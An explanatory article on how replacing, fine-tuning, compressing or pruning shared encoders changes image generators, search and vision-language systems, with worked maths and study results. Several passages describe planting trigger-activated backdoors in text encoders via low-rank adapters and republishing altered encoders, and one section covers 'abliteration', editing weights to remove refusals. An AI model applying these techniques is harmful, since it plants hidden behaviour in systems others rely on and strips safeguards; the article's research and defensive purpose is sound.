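# Safety of replaceable encoders inside larger AI systems

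## What encoders do and why systems share them

An encoder is a model that turns text, an image or some other input into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for another part of an AI system to use. Image generators, chatbots that accept pictures, document search engines and content filters commonly contain at least one. Most builders take an encoder that another organisation has published and fit the rest of the system around it. The encoder therefore remains a separate piece, and anyone who can edit the system's files can replace it with another model or an altered copy of the original. This creates a safety problem because the other parts stay the same, and the builder may have tested them only with the original encoder.

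### An image generator in three parts

Stable Diffusion is a simple example. It is an open image generator whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. The text encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors. The denoiser starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by those vectors. To save computation, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which the image decoder then expands into pixels. In symbols, the image is D(Φ(z, E(prompt))), where E is the text encoder, z the starting noise, Φ the full run of the denoiser and D the decoder.

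The words of the prompt never reach the denoiser or the decoder. They affect the picture only through E(prompt), which enters the denoiser by a mechanism called cross-attention. At each step, every region of the unfinished picture receives a weighted mixture of the text vectors, with more weight on the vectors that match that region best. Stable Diffusion also computes each step twice, once with the prompt's vectors and once without them, and multiplies the difference between the two results by a factor greater than one. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but it also amplifies anything else the vectors carry.

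### Embeddings, similarity and CLIP

An encoder's output is usually called an embedding. It can be one vector for the whole input or a sequence with one vector per token (a word or a fragment of a word). *Scale as a Modality* (2026) describes a generator in which every prompt becomes 128 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, about 262,000 numbers in all. A single number means little to a human reader, but the vectors' positions relative to one another matter.

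Engineers mostly compare vectors using cosine similarity. They multiply two vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from -1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) still gives 0.96, because the result doesn't depend on length.

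The same cosine similarity can mean different things for different encoders. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, compared the embeddings of unrelated words in the form the generator receives. The similarity was 0.47 for T5-XXL, a text encoder from Google, and 0.91 for the language model that the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 uses as its text encoder. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be unusually high for T5-XXL but ordinary for Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder, so a cosine similarity alone does not prove that two encoders behave alike.

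CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), made this kind of comparison popular. It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them online. In each round of this contrastive training, the encoders process 32,768 pairs. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the task as picking out the one text that belonged to a given image.

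Suppose a training batch contains photographs of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each with its caption, and the dog photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with the dog, bus and soup captions. The training procedure multiplies these by a scale factor, say 20, to get 6, 4 and 2, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function (raise e to each number, then divide by the total). The dog caption gets about 87%, the bus caption 12% and the soup caption under 2%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct caption's probability, here 0.14. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce this penalty, and does the same for every other image and for every caption across the images. Matching pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less similar. Afterwards, a user can compare photographs with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" to sort them into categories that nobody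 labelled in training.

### Why builders reuse encoders and freeze them

The obvious reason to share an encoder is the cost of training one. OpenAI's largest training run for CLIP used 592 V100 graphics processors for 18 days, and the largest version built as a vision transformer, the design most later systems adopted, took 256 for 12 days. Few builders have that hardware, and fewer have the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP. OpenAI put the trained weights online, and they ended up in a great many products, although its model card for CLIP listed deployed uses as out of scope.

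A builder who downloads an encoder can keep training it with the rest of the system or freeze it, which means leaving its weights unchanged while the other parts learn to use its output. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, report that many developers of vision-language models, which are language models that also take images, freeze the encoder to avoid degrading it. Their examples are LLaVA, which uses a frozen CLIP vision encoder, and MiniGPT, which uses a frozen EVA ViT-G/14. The worry about degradation is reasonable because a builder's own training set is usually far smaller and narrower than the encoder's original one, and further training on it can reduce the range of inputs the encoder handles well.

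Freezing the encoder is common but far from universal. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vision encoder in Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL began with CLIP-style training, and the developers then unfroze it and trained it jointly with the language model.

When builders freeze the same encoder, their systems share an identical component, so a modification made for one system also fits the others. Kim and Qi note that a copy of CLIP's text encoder retrained to suppress unwanted content can be moved to any generator that still relies on CLIP. Abdulrahman and colleagues modified T5-XXL for one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then used the modification without further training in two larger ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell, where it still improved how well images matched their prompts.

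### Which systems use which encoders

Image generators have gained text encoders over several years. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, count one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two in its successor SDXL, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, list the second encoder among the reasons that model is larger than earlier versions. The reason to combine different kinds of encoder is that they supply different information. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) contrasts CLIP, which was trained to align its text vectors with images, with T5, which was trained on text alone. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), CLIP gives Stable Diffusion 3 a coarse summary of the whole prompt, and T5-XXL supplies the detail. *HiDream-I1* (2025) describes adding a general-purpose chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,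 for deeper understanding of the prompt.

Most newer generators have dropped the collection and kept only the language model. FLUX.2 takes its text vectors from a Mistral vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3-VL in the same role. In a 2026 blog post, Somepalli and Somepalli matched the file hashes of Z-Image's text encoder to those of the public Qwen3-4B release, which confirms that Z-Image's makers never altered the encoder.

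| Image generator | Text encoder or encoders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP-L | Chen and colleagues |
| SDXL | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | Chen and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | Chen and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP, T5 | *Demystifying Flux Architecture* |
| HiDream-I1 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL, Llama 3.1 8B | *HiDream-I1* |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral-3 24B | Black Forest Labs |
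| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | Somepalli and Somepalli |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | Qwen3-8B | Abdulrahman and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Abdulrahman and colleagues |

Chat models may not be the best text encoders, despite their popularity. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained generators that differed only in their text encoder. T5Gemma, a descendant of T5, did better than the chat models and the CLIP-type encoder they tried, and the larger T5Gemma did not reliably beat the smaller one. They also found that one strong encoder, with a bigger trainable layer between it and the denoiser, can work better than several encoders together. A few developers now omit the separate text encoder. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a generator without one, whereas HiDream-I1 had four a year earlier.

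Vision-language models also reuse existing encoders. *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B as SigLIP 2, a later Google encoder related to CLIP. Qwen3-VL-8B is itself the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1, which therefore depends on an encoder that contains another company's encoder.

CLIP also influences systems that do not contain it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the compilers of LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep, and that others then trained OpenCLIP, an independent replica, on those pairs. The makers of Qwen-Image-2.0 likewise discard training images whose captions score too low on a CLIP filter.

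### How an encoder can change

Replacing the whole model is only the most visible way to change an encoder.

- Someone can install a different model. Ganz and Müller (2026), in *The Weight Is Over*, took the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder out of a small FLUX.2-klein and put in a 0.6-billion-parameter one, followed by a small network that translates its vectors into the kind the denoiser expects. Memory for text encoding fell from 8 GB to under 2 GB. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a swap on the image side: its researchers replaced the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with one for medical scans, and trained a new connecting layer and then the language model to suit it.
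- Fine-tuning keeps the model and continues its training, so that any of its weights may shift. The retrained copies of CLIP that Kim and Qi discuss are of this kind.
- A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones whose effect is summed with theirs. The one that Abdulrahman and colleagues trained for T5-XXL has 116 million parameters, against roughly 4.7 billion in the encoder by the count in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). Training it took 42 hours' worth of one H100 processor, a tiny fraction of what it costs to build an encoder.
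- Storing each weight with fewer bits shrinks the file and rounds every number in it. TensorTemplar, in *FLUX.2 Text Encoder (FP8)*, offers a third-party copy of FLUX.2's encoder that needs about 24 GB of graphics memory instead of 48.
- The system can take its vectors from another layer. A language model computes a set of vectors at each of its layers, and Z-Image uses those of the second-to-last. *GRAN-TED* (2025) cites research in which an average over all layers, after normalisation, worked better than any single one. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs* found that language models did worse than T5 when the generator received only their last layer.
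- The input can change before it reaches the encoder. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, up to a limit: *TextTIGER* (2025) gives 77 tokens for CLIP, 512 for T5 and 4,096 for Qwen-Image, so a long prompt that fits one encoder loses its ending in another. For images the equivalent is resizing. Google's Gemma 3 works at a fixed 896 by 896 pixels and InternVL3.5 at 448, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

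Changing the output layer, tokenizer or image size does not alter the weight file, so the hash comparison that established which encoder Z-Image uses would not detect such a change.

Ganz and Müller changed an encoder deliberately and measured the images that came out. Other people change one carelessly, by loading a close relative of the right model or a compressed copy and never checking the result. The software may give no warning. Somepalli and Somepalli replaced Z-Image's Qwen3 with Qwen3-VL, hoping to prompt the generator with pictures. The two models have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so the system ran, and the images looked good until the researchers noticed fine-grained artifacts all over them.

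A malicious change is one that somebody hides from the people who will use the encoder. Liu and Zhang consider an attacker who has a published vision encoder and a collection of images but knows nothing about the systems that will adopt the encoder. The attacker alters the encoder and puts it back online. An attacker can use the same technique as a well-meaning developer. Chen and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 3 with low-rank adapters, which Abdulrahman and colleagues used to improve images. The attack needed to train fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders contain.

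Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In their illustration, the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter and turns a request for a dog on a bench into a picture of a bird.

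## How a changed encoder alters a system whose other parts stay fixed

An attacker who plants a trigger in an encoder wants the system to behave normally on every other input. Whether it does depends on how far the altered encoder moves the embeddings of those inputs and how strongly the rest of the system responds to that movement. The same two factors determine whether the system still behaves normally after someone carelessly swaps the encoder or replaces it with a compressed copy.

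### The first-order change in output

Call the encoder f and everything after it g, so that an input x produces the output g(f(x)). In an image generator, g is the denoiser and the image decoder, started from the same noise each time. In a search engine, g compares the query's vector with stored document vectors and ranks the documents. Now replace f with f' and leave g alone. The embedding moves by the drift vector Δ(x) = f'(x) - f(x), and the new output is g(f(x) + Δ(x)). If g is smooth and the drift is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

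g(f'(x)) - g(f(x)) ≈ J(f(x)) Δ(x)

J is the Jacobian of g, a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each embedding number. The change in output is therefore J times the drift.

Suppose the encoder f produces an embedding with two numbers, a and b, and the fixed component g returns 10a + 0.1b. A drift of 0.05 in a changes the output by 0.5, while the same drift in b changes it by 0.005. The direction of the drift can therefore matter as much as its size. In a real system, training fits g to the vectors that f produces, so g may work poorly on vectors unlike those.

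The approximation fails when f' is an unrelated model, because the drift is then large. It also fails when g's output jumps, as a search engine's does when a different document takes first place. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different condition for such cases. It studies quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. If rounding changes no score by more than ε, the top result stays first as long as it leads by at least 2ε, because its score can fall by ε while a challenger's rises by ε. If ε is 0.01, a document scoring 0.71 can lose first place to one scoring 0.70 but not to one scoring 0.60.

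One of their experiments isolates the effect of g by using the vectors of a single text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, in both a classifier and a nearest-neighbour search. Cutting the encoder's weights to 4 bits changed 8.6% of the classifier's answers and 41.2% of the search's top results, averaged over three datasets. The encoder and its drift were the same in both cases, so the difference came from g. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to training. A classifier learns to separate the right class from every other class, whereas retrieval training separates a document only from the few others it happens to be compared with, which leaves many near-ties.

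### Why a swap can run and still fail

Software that connects an encoder to a downstream part typically checks that the vectors have the expected number of entries, but it cannot check what the entries mean. Two good encoders can give them completely different meanings. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training usually scores an encoder only on the distances or dot products between its vectors (a dot product is cosine similarity before dividing by the vectors' lengths). If Q is a rotation or reflection, then (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v for every pair u and v. Applying Q to an encoder's whole output therefore leaves the training score unchanged, so the score does not favor one orientation over another.

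One encoder might map dogs to (1, 0) and buses to (0, 1), and another might do the reverse. Both separate dogs from buses perfectly. But a classifier built on the first encoder treats a high first number as "dog", so it would get every picture wrong with the second, without any error message.

Maystre and colleagues tested every pairing of seven public text encoders, using one to embed the documents and the other to embed the queries. Retrieval failed almost completely when the two encoders differed. The researchers then embedded 10,000 documents with both encoders and computed the rotation that brought the two sets of vectors closest together. Applying this rotation made retrieval work across encoders, because they had held much the same information in different orientations. On two of three tasks, a stronger query encoder could then improve the results substantially.

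They also proved a limit on the error that the best such correction leaves. If the dot products of two encoders differ by at most δ in root mean square, some rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between matching vectors, where D is the number of entries in each vector. For D = 512 and δ = 0.001, √(2D)·δ is 0.032. The distances for the seven encoders were well below the bound.

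Image generators have the same problem. *GlueGen* (2023) reports that putting a new text encoder directly into an existing generator does not work, because the image side is still fitted to the old encoder's vectors. It solves this with a trained network between the encoder and the generator, the approach Ganz and Müller later took with FLUX.2-klein. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, the researchers added a linear layer to match the vector sizes but still trained a new denoiser for each encoder, which took about seven days each time. Retraining also delays updates at companies. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving to a new embedding version can take months or even quarters because downstream models must be retrained, so the system's developers train a linear map from the new embeddings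 back to the old ones.

Improving an encoder can make the whole system worse, even if the downstream part is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same vector. A second model that uses those vectors to tell dog breeds apart then loses the information it needs, and retraining can't recover it. Traditional software avoids this problem because each module has an explicit specification that lets engineers exchange it, but Wu and colleagues point out that learned models have no such specification.

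### The drift score

To compare an original encoder with a changed copy, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, use the score

drift = 1 - cos(f(x), f'(x))

The drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. If f(x) = (1, 2, 2) and f'(x) = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each vector has length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9 and the drift is 1/9, or about 0.11.

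Like cosine similarity, the score ignores length, so it would be 0 even if g received a vector twice as long in the same direction. It also contains no information about g, so g's output can change by very different amounts for two inputs with equal drift. The score is meaningful only when the two encoders share an orientation, as an original and its fine-tuned copy usually do. For independently trained encoders, it can be high even if a rotation would make them interchangeable.

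### Damage near a planted style

Chen and Zhu changed the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the denoiser and image decoder fixed. They planted backdoors with an existing method that ties a trigger character to a chosen target. In separate experiments, the targets were black-and-white pictures, blurry pictures and dogs. Chen and Zhu then tested prompts without a trigger.

The test for the black-and-white target used 120 prompts near the planted style. Each combined one of 20 subjects, such as a woman, a city or a robot, with one of six phrases, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo". Another 120 prompts served as controls and paired the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". The blurry test followed the same pattern. The dog test paired 20 dog-related subjects, such as a puppy and a husky, with the neutral phrases.

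| Planted target | Mean drift near the target, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 9.43 times |
| Blurry | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

Some of the prompts near a target drifted much further than the mean, while drift in the controls was consistently near zero. Dividing by a number near zero can give a large ratio even when the drift is small, so the effect on the pictures is the more important evidence. Chen and Zhu generated each picture twice from the same random seed, once with the original encoder and once with the changed one. A separate, unmodified CLIP model then scored how well each picture matched its prompt.

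The attacker had trained the encoder to produce black-and-white pictures when the trigger appeared, which made the system worse at ordinary requests for them. For requests close to the black-and-white style, the score fell by up to 0.10, or 33.4%. Scores for the controls barely changed, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (t = -3.61, p < 0.001). In one example, a request for a black and white photo of a cat produced a colour picture.

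For dogs, Chen and Zhu found no significant shift (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). They argue that the worst cases still suffered, but their numbers offer little support for this. In the worst 5% of prompts, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, and in the worst 1%, the controls did slightly worse.

Their explanation is that the backdoor bends the embedding space around its target. Let x₀ be the target and x₀ + δ a prompt close to it in meaning. To first order,

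Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + Mδ

where M describes how quickly the drift changes as one moves away from the target. The attacker's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target and also penalises changes to clean prompts. The target itself therefore hardly moves, and the first term is small. Most of the drift nearby comes from Mδ. Chen and Zhu call M low-rank, which means that it acts along only a few directions. Prompts that differ from the target in one of those directions move a lot, and they move together.

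Two measurements support this account. Chen and Zhu swapped one style phrase for another and measured the ratio of the resulting change in drift to the change in the original embedding. Near the planted style, this ratio was higher than among controls, and the two leading directions accounted for more of the variation in drift. A style such as black-and-white can apply to any subject, so many prompts share one direction, and changing that direction affects them all. The result was weaker for dogs, possibly because they occupy a more compact region.

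The effect also depends on how the attacker changes the encoder. Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor that alters only the vector of one placeholder token and leaves the encoder's other weights frozen. The match between prompts and pictures stayed almost the same near the planted style. Two further attacks, one targeting cats in a diffusion model and the other targeting lorikeets in an image encoder, also caused drift in related inputs.

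The study's main weakness is its old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. It has one small CLIP encoder, whereas many current generators use large language models. The controls are also incomplete. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on general captions for comparison but tested it only on general prompts, so they did not establish how much harmless fine-tuning would affect results on the black-and-white prompts.

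### How averages hide the damage

Earlier work on the same attack reported only a small fall in the average match between prompts and pictures, from about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu attribute the small fall to the test set, because a general collection such as MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, contains few requests for any one style.

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, each scored out of 100, and a changed encoder lowers the score on 100 of them by 10 points each. The mean score falls by only 0.1, which most developers would dismiss as noise. To find the damage, a tester would need to look at the affected prompts separately, and so would need some idea of which ones they are.

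An average can also stay level because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others, even though users who relied on the lost answers are worse off. Zhou and colleagues used a CLIP model to search 4,000 photographs by caption, then cut its weights to 4 bits. The share of captions whose correct photograph came first fell by only 1.3%, but 24.6% of the top results changed. One correct answer in nine became wrong, and nearly as many wrong answers became right.

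### Fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune an encoder for one task can unintentionally cause much larger losses than the backdoors did. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder on small sets of images, such as 1,600 satellite photographs, and kept the text encoder frozen. Xia then used the changed image encoder to classify CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 everyday categories, by comparing its vectors for the pictures with the text encoder's vectors for the category names, which are part of the fixed g.

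The original model classified 61.3% of the pictures correctly. After full fine-tuning on satellite photographs, it kept 41.2% of that accuracy, classifying about 25% of the pictures correctly. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter reduced accuracy far less.

| New task | Full fine-tuning: accuracy on new task | Full fine-tuning: old accuracy kept | Adapter: accuracy on new task | Adapter: old accuracy kept |
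|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 97.2% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Pet breeds | 88.3% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| Textures | 71.8% | 21.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 94.6% | 7.0% | 80.8% | 67.2% |

A developer who tested only the new task would choose full fine-tuning for satellite photographs and traffic signs, but would see a warning in the drift score. Across 48 training runs on the first two tasks, Xia found a rank correlation of -0.92 between the accuracy kept and drift, which was measured using only unlabelled images from the new task. How much the weights changed was a less reliable guide. One run that trained only the last block of the encoder changed the weights more than a run that trained all of them, yet it kept 83.8% of the old accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the other run. Xia also undid much of the damage by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights,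 which raised the share of old accuracy kept from 43.9% to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the satellite photographs. All these results come from short training runs on one family of models.

How vectors are positioned relative to their neighbours matters, as well as how far each one moves. In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 (an image encoder trained without captions). They found that forgetting tracked changes in the overall arrangement of the vectors more closely than it tracked the straight-line distance between each image's old and new vectors. Their training method, which keeps each image's nearest neighbours near it, reduced forgetting more than keeping every vector close to its old position.

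### Reduced precision and pruning

Zhou and colleagues also tested a question-answering system that fetches passages from a collection of 2.68 million and has a language model answer from them. They reduced only the query encoder's precision, to 4 bits. The language model was unchanged and ran without randomness, so the encoder caused every changed answer. Depending on the rounding method, between 24% and 32% of answers to 2,255 questions changed. Accuracy, usually measured as the share of answers that exactly match a reference, changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. More answers became wrong than became right. At 3 bits, the encoder returned almost random passages, and the system did worse than the language model with no passages at all.

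Six rounding methods, some designed to minimise error, reduced the problem to different degrees, but none removed it. Giving extra bits to the layers that most affected the gap between first and second place helped more than giving them to the layers with the largest rounding error. This fits the first-order account, in which an error's effect depends on how g responds to it.

Drift does not always make a system worse. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) compressed ten CLIP-type models with 16 methods. They measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, among other properties. When they rounded both encoders to 8 bits without further training, calibration error rose by 98%. But calibration improved in nearly 40% of all their 8-bit tests, and in 8.5% accuracy improved too. Some of the models they retrained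 during compression beat the original. Among these, larger gains tended to come with embeddings less like the original ones, though the correlation was weak (r = -0.32).

Much of the calibration damage came from the scale factor that CLIP applies to its similarities. This number is outside the encoders, and the developers had set it for the original vectors. When Bouguerra and colleagues adjusted it for the compressed vectors, average calibration error fell to 1.1%, below the 6.9% of the uncompressed models. This small change to g was enough, but making it required knowing that g had to be adjusted.

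Pruning sets some of an encoder's weights to zero to save computation. *Prune Once* (2026) describes removing 65% of the weights from the larger of SDXL's two text encoders and 30% from the smaller. Two established pruning methods often produced pictures that omitted or distorted details such as silver zippers or a combination lock. The paper's own method preserved these details better, but scored only slightly higher on a standard measure of picture quality (20.67, against 20.47 and 20.43). These comparisons cover a handful of prompts, so they illustrate the kind of loss but don't establish how common it is.

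### Removing refusals from a language model

Many open language models circulate in "uncensored" copies, with weights edited to stop the model from refusing requests. This edit is commonly called "abliteration". Image generators now use language models as text encoders, so an uncensored copy can end up inside an image generator. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether the edit changes anything besides refusals.

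Fafuła used a system in which several AI analysts prepare and debate a case for or against a stock, and a final model then bets on whether the price will rise or fall in the coming week. He changed only the final model, keeping the analysts' work and the instructions fixed. He compared the original versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with copies that a single maker had edited to remove refusals. Across 60 Warsaw stocks, 18 weeks and five repetitions, the four models made a total of 21,600 decisions. The originals never refused, so any difference between them and the edited copies was a side effect of the editing.

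The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. This held whether the market rose or fell that week. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's confidence fell by 0.008 while Qwen's rose by 0.109, so a developer could not have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other. The edited Qwen followed formatting instructions as well as before, so an ordinary check of that kind would have missed the change.

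The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the form a model expects. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded a complete run and repeated it with the original template. Without that check, he would have attributed the template's effects to the edited weights.

The increase in optimism was the only result that confirmed a prediction registered in advance. The study covers one task in Polish, and the author notes that the models may have become more positive in general, not just about finance. The study also measured written decisions, but an image generator uses a language model's internal vectors, not its answers. *GRAN-TED* warns that, for this reason, tests of a language model's answers are a poor guide to its quality as a text encoder. To learn how an uncensored copy affects pictures, a developer would have to put it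 into the generator and compare the results on prompts unrelated to refusals.

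## Text encoders in image generators

An altered text encoder can change a picture only through the vectors that reach the denoiser. How much it can control the picture depends on how the denoiser uses those vectors and whether the denoiser can get the same information elsewhere.

### From the prompt to the denoiser

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes how the first versions of Stable Diffusion prepare a prompt. A tokenizer converts the text to lower case, splits it into tokens and pads the sequence to a fixed length. CLIP's text encoder then turns each token into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

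These vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety methods for image generators, gives the calculation in each layer as

new h = h + softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

h holds the denoiser's current numbers for each region of the unfinished picture. The layer computes the queries Q from h, and the keys K and values V from the text vectors. QKᵀ scores how well each region matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into weights. The layer then adds each region's weighted mixture of values to that region's numbers.

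With the prompt "a dog on a bench", a region where the animal is beginning to form might have scaled scores of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bench". If the other tokens are negligible, the weights are 88% and 12%. If an altered encoder gives "dog" the vector that belongs to "bird", the key and the value both change, because the layer computes both from that vector. The region then receives mostly the value for "bird".

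Some newer generators arrange attention differently. In Z-Image, text and image vectors share the same attention layers throughout, as Somepalli and Somepalli explain. The denoiser still gets all its information about the prompt from the text vectors.

### What the denoiser can and cannot recover

Suppose one user asks the original Stable Diffusion for "a photo of Turkey" and another asks for "a photo of turkey". The system converts both prompts to lower case before encoding them, so they get the same embedding, and the same starting noise produces the same picture. The denoiser may be able to draw both the country and the bird, but nothing in its input shows which one each user wanted.

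Information theory states the general rule. If the picture depends on the prompt only through the embedding, then

I(prompt; picture) ≤ I(prompt; embedding)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No amount of further training can get around this limit while the encoder stays the same. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an image generator, compares the text encoder to a sensor for this reason: whatever a weak encoder discards is missing both when the denoiser trains and when people use it.

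Boogu-Image's developers tested the effect of encoder size by training a one-billion-parameter denoiser with frozen Qwen3 encoders of 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, keeping the data and settings the same. Larger encoders led to higher scores on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the requested number, colour and position. However, Zeng and colleagues found no reliable gain from a larger T5Gemma, so size is not the only factor.

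A denoiser can fill in some details that the encoder drops, using what it learned from its training pictures. If the encoder drops "sink" from a request for a kitchen with a sink, one may appear anyway because most kitchens have one. Information about the dropped word may also survive in the vectors of neighbouring tokens. Arbitrary details, such as the number of cups on a table or the wording of a sign, are harder to fill in.

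Somepalli and Somepalli saw this happen when they used Z-Image to make variations of existing pictures. They passed each picture through a language model that can process images, then fed vectors from different layers to the denoiser, which they left unchanged. Vectors from earlier layers preserved the number of objects and the layout. With later layers, the counts and colours changed, and lettering often became random characters. The later vectors apparently still encoded the presence of writing, but no longer which words it contained. Somepalli and Somepalli reported these observations in a blog post, based on example images and without measuring error rates.

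Information can also be present but in a form unfamiliar to the image generator. Putting Qwen3-VL into Z-Image produced artifacts. Restoring the original Qwen3 language weights and keeping only the image-processing parts of Qwen3-VL removed them.

*SafeText* (2025) reports that changing the direction of an unsafe prompt's embedding removed far more unsafe content than changing the embedding's length.

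### The encoder change in Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI replaced the text encoder in its main product, Stable Diffusion. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a "brand new text encoder (OpenCLIP)" from LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-2B image collection, and credited it with much better pictures. The new encoder produced vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so the old denoiser could not have accepted them. According to a copy of the release notes on Hugging Face, the company trained the new model from scratch, with a denoiser that had as many parameters as version 1.5's.

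Users soon noticed that familiar prompts had stopped working. Many had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular game artist, but version 2.0 no longer imitated him. Celebrities and nude images were also harder to generate. Some users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied removing artists and attributed the change to the new encoder: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." Fortune (2022) likewise reports that the loss of adult content came from cleaned training data and the other losses from the way the tool encoded its input.

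Mostaque's explanation is plausible. An encoder trained on many pictures captioned with an artist's name can give that name a vector closely tied to the artist's style. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* states that OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, which might have contained fewer such examples. But OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data, as Mostaque pointed out, so he could not have counted the artists in it and was presumably inferring their presence from how the model behaved.

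The training data had also changed. Stability AI's model card describes a filter for unsafe images with a threshold of 0.1, which the card calls conservative. The filter removed many harmless pictures along with the adult ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate.

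Version 2.1 followed two weeks later and offers a partial experiment, because it kept the new encoder.

| | From 1.5 to 2.0 | From 2.0 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP replaced by OpenCLIP | Unchanged |
| Denoiser | New, trained from scratch | Further training of the 2.0 denoiser |
| Training data | New selection with a strict adult-content filter | More data and a looser filter |
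| Reported effect | Artist names, celebrities and people worked less well | People improved and many old prompts worked again |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 used the same text encoder, so the encoder cannot explain why images of people improved in 2.1. The improvement fits Stability AI's account that the filter on the training data had caused much of the problem.

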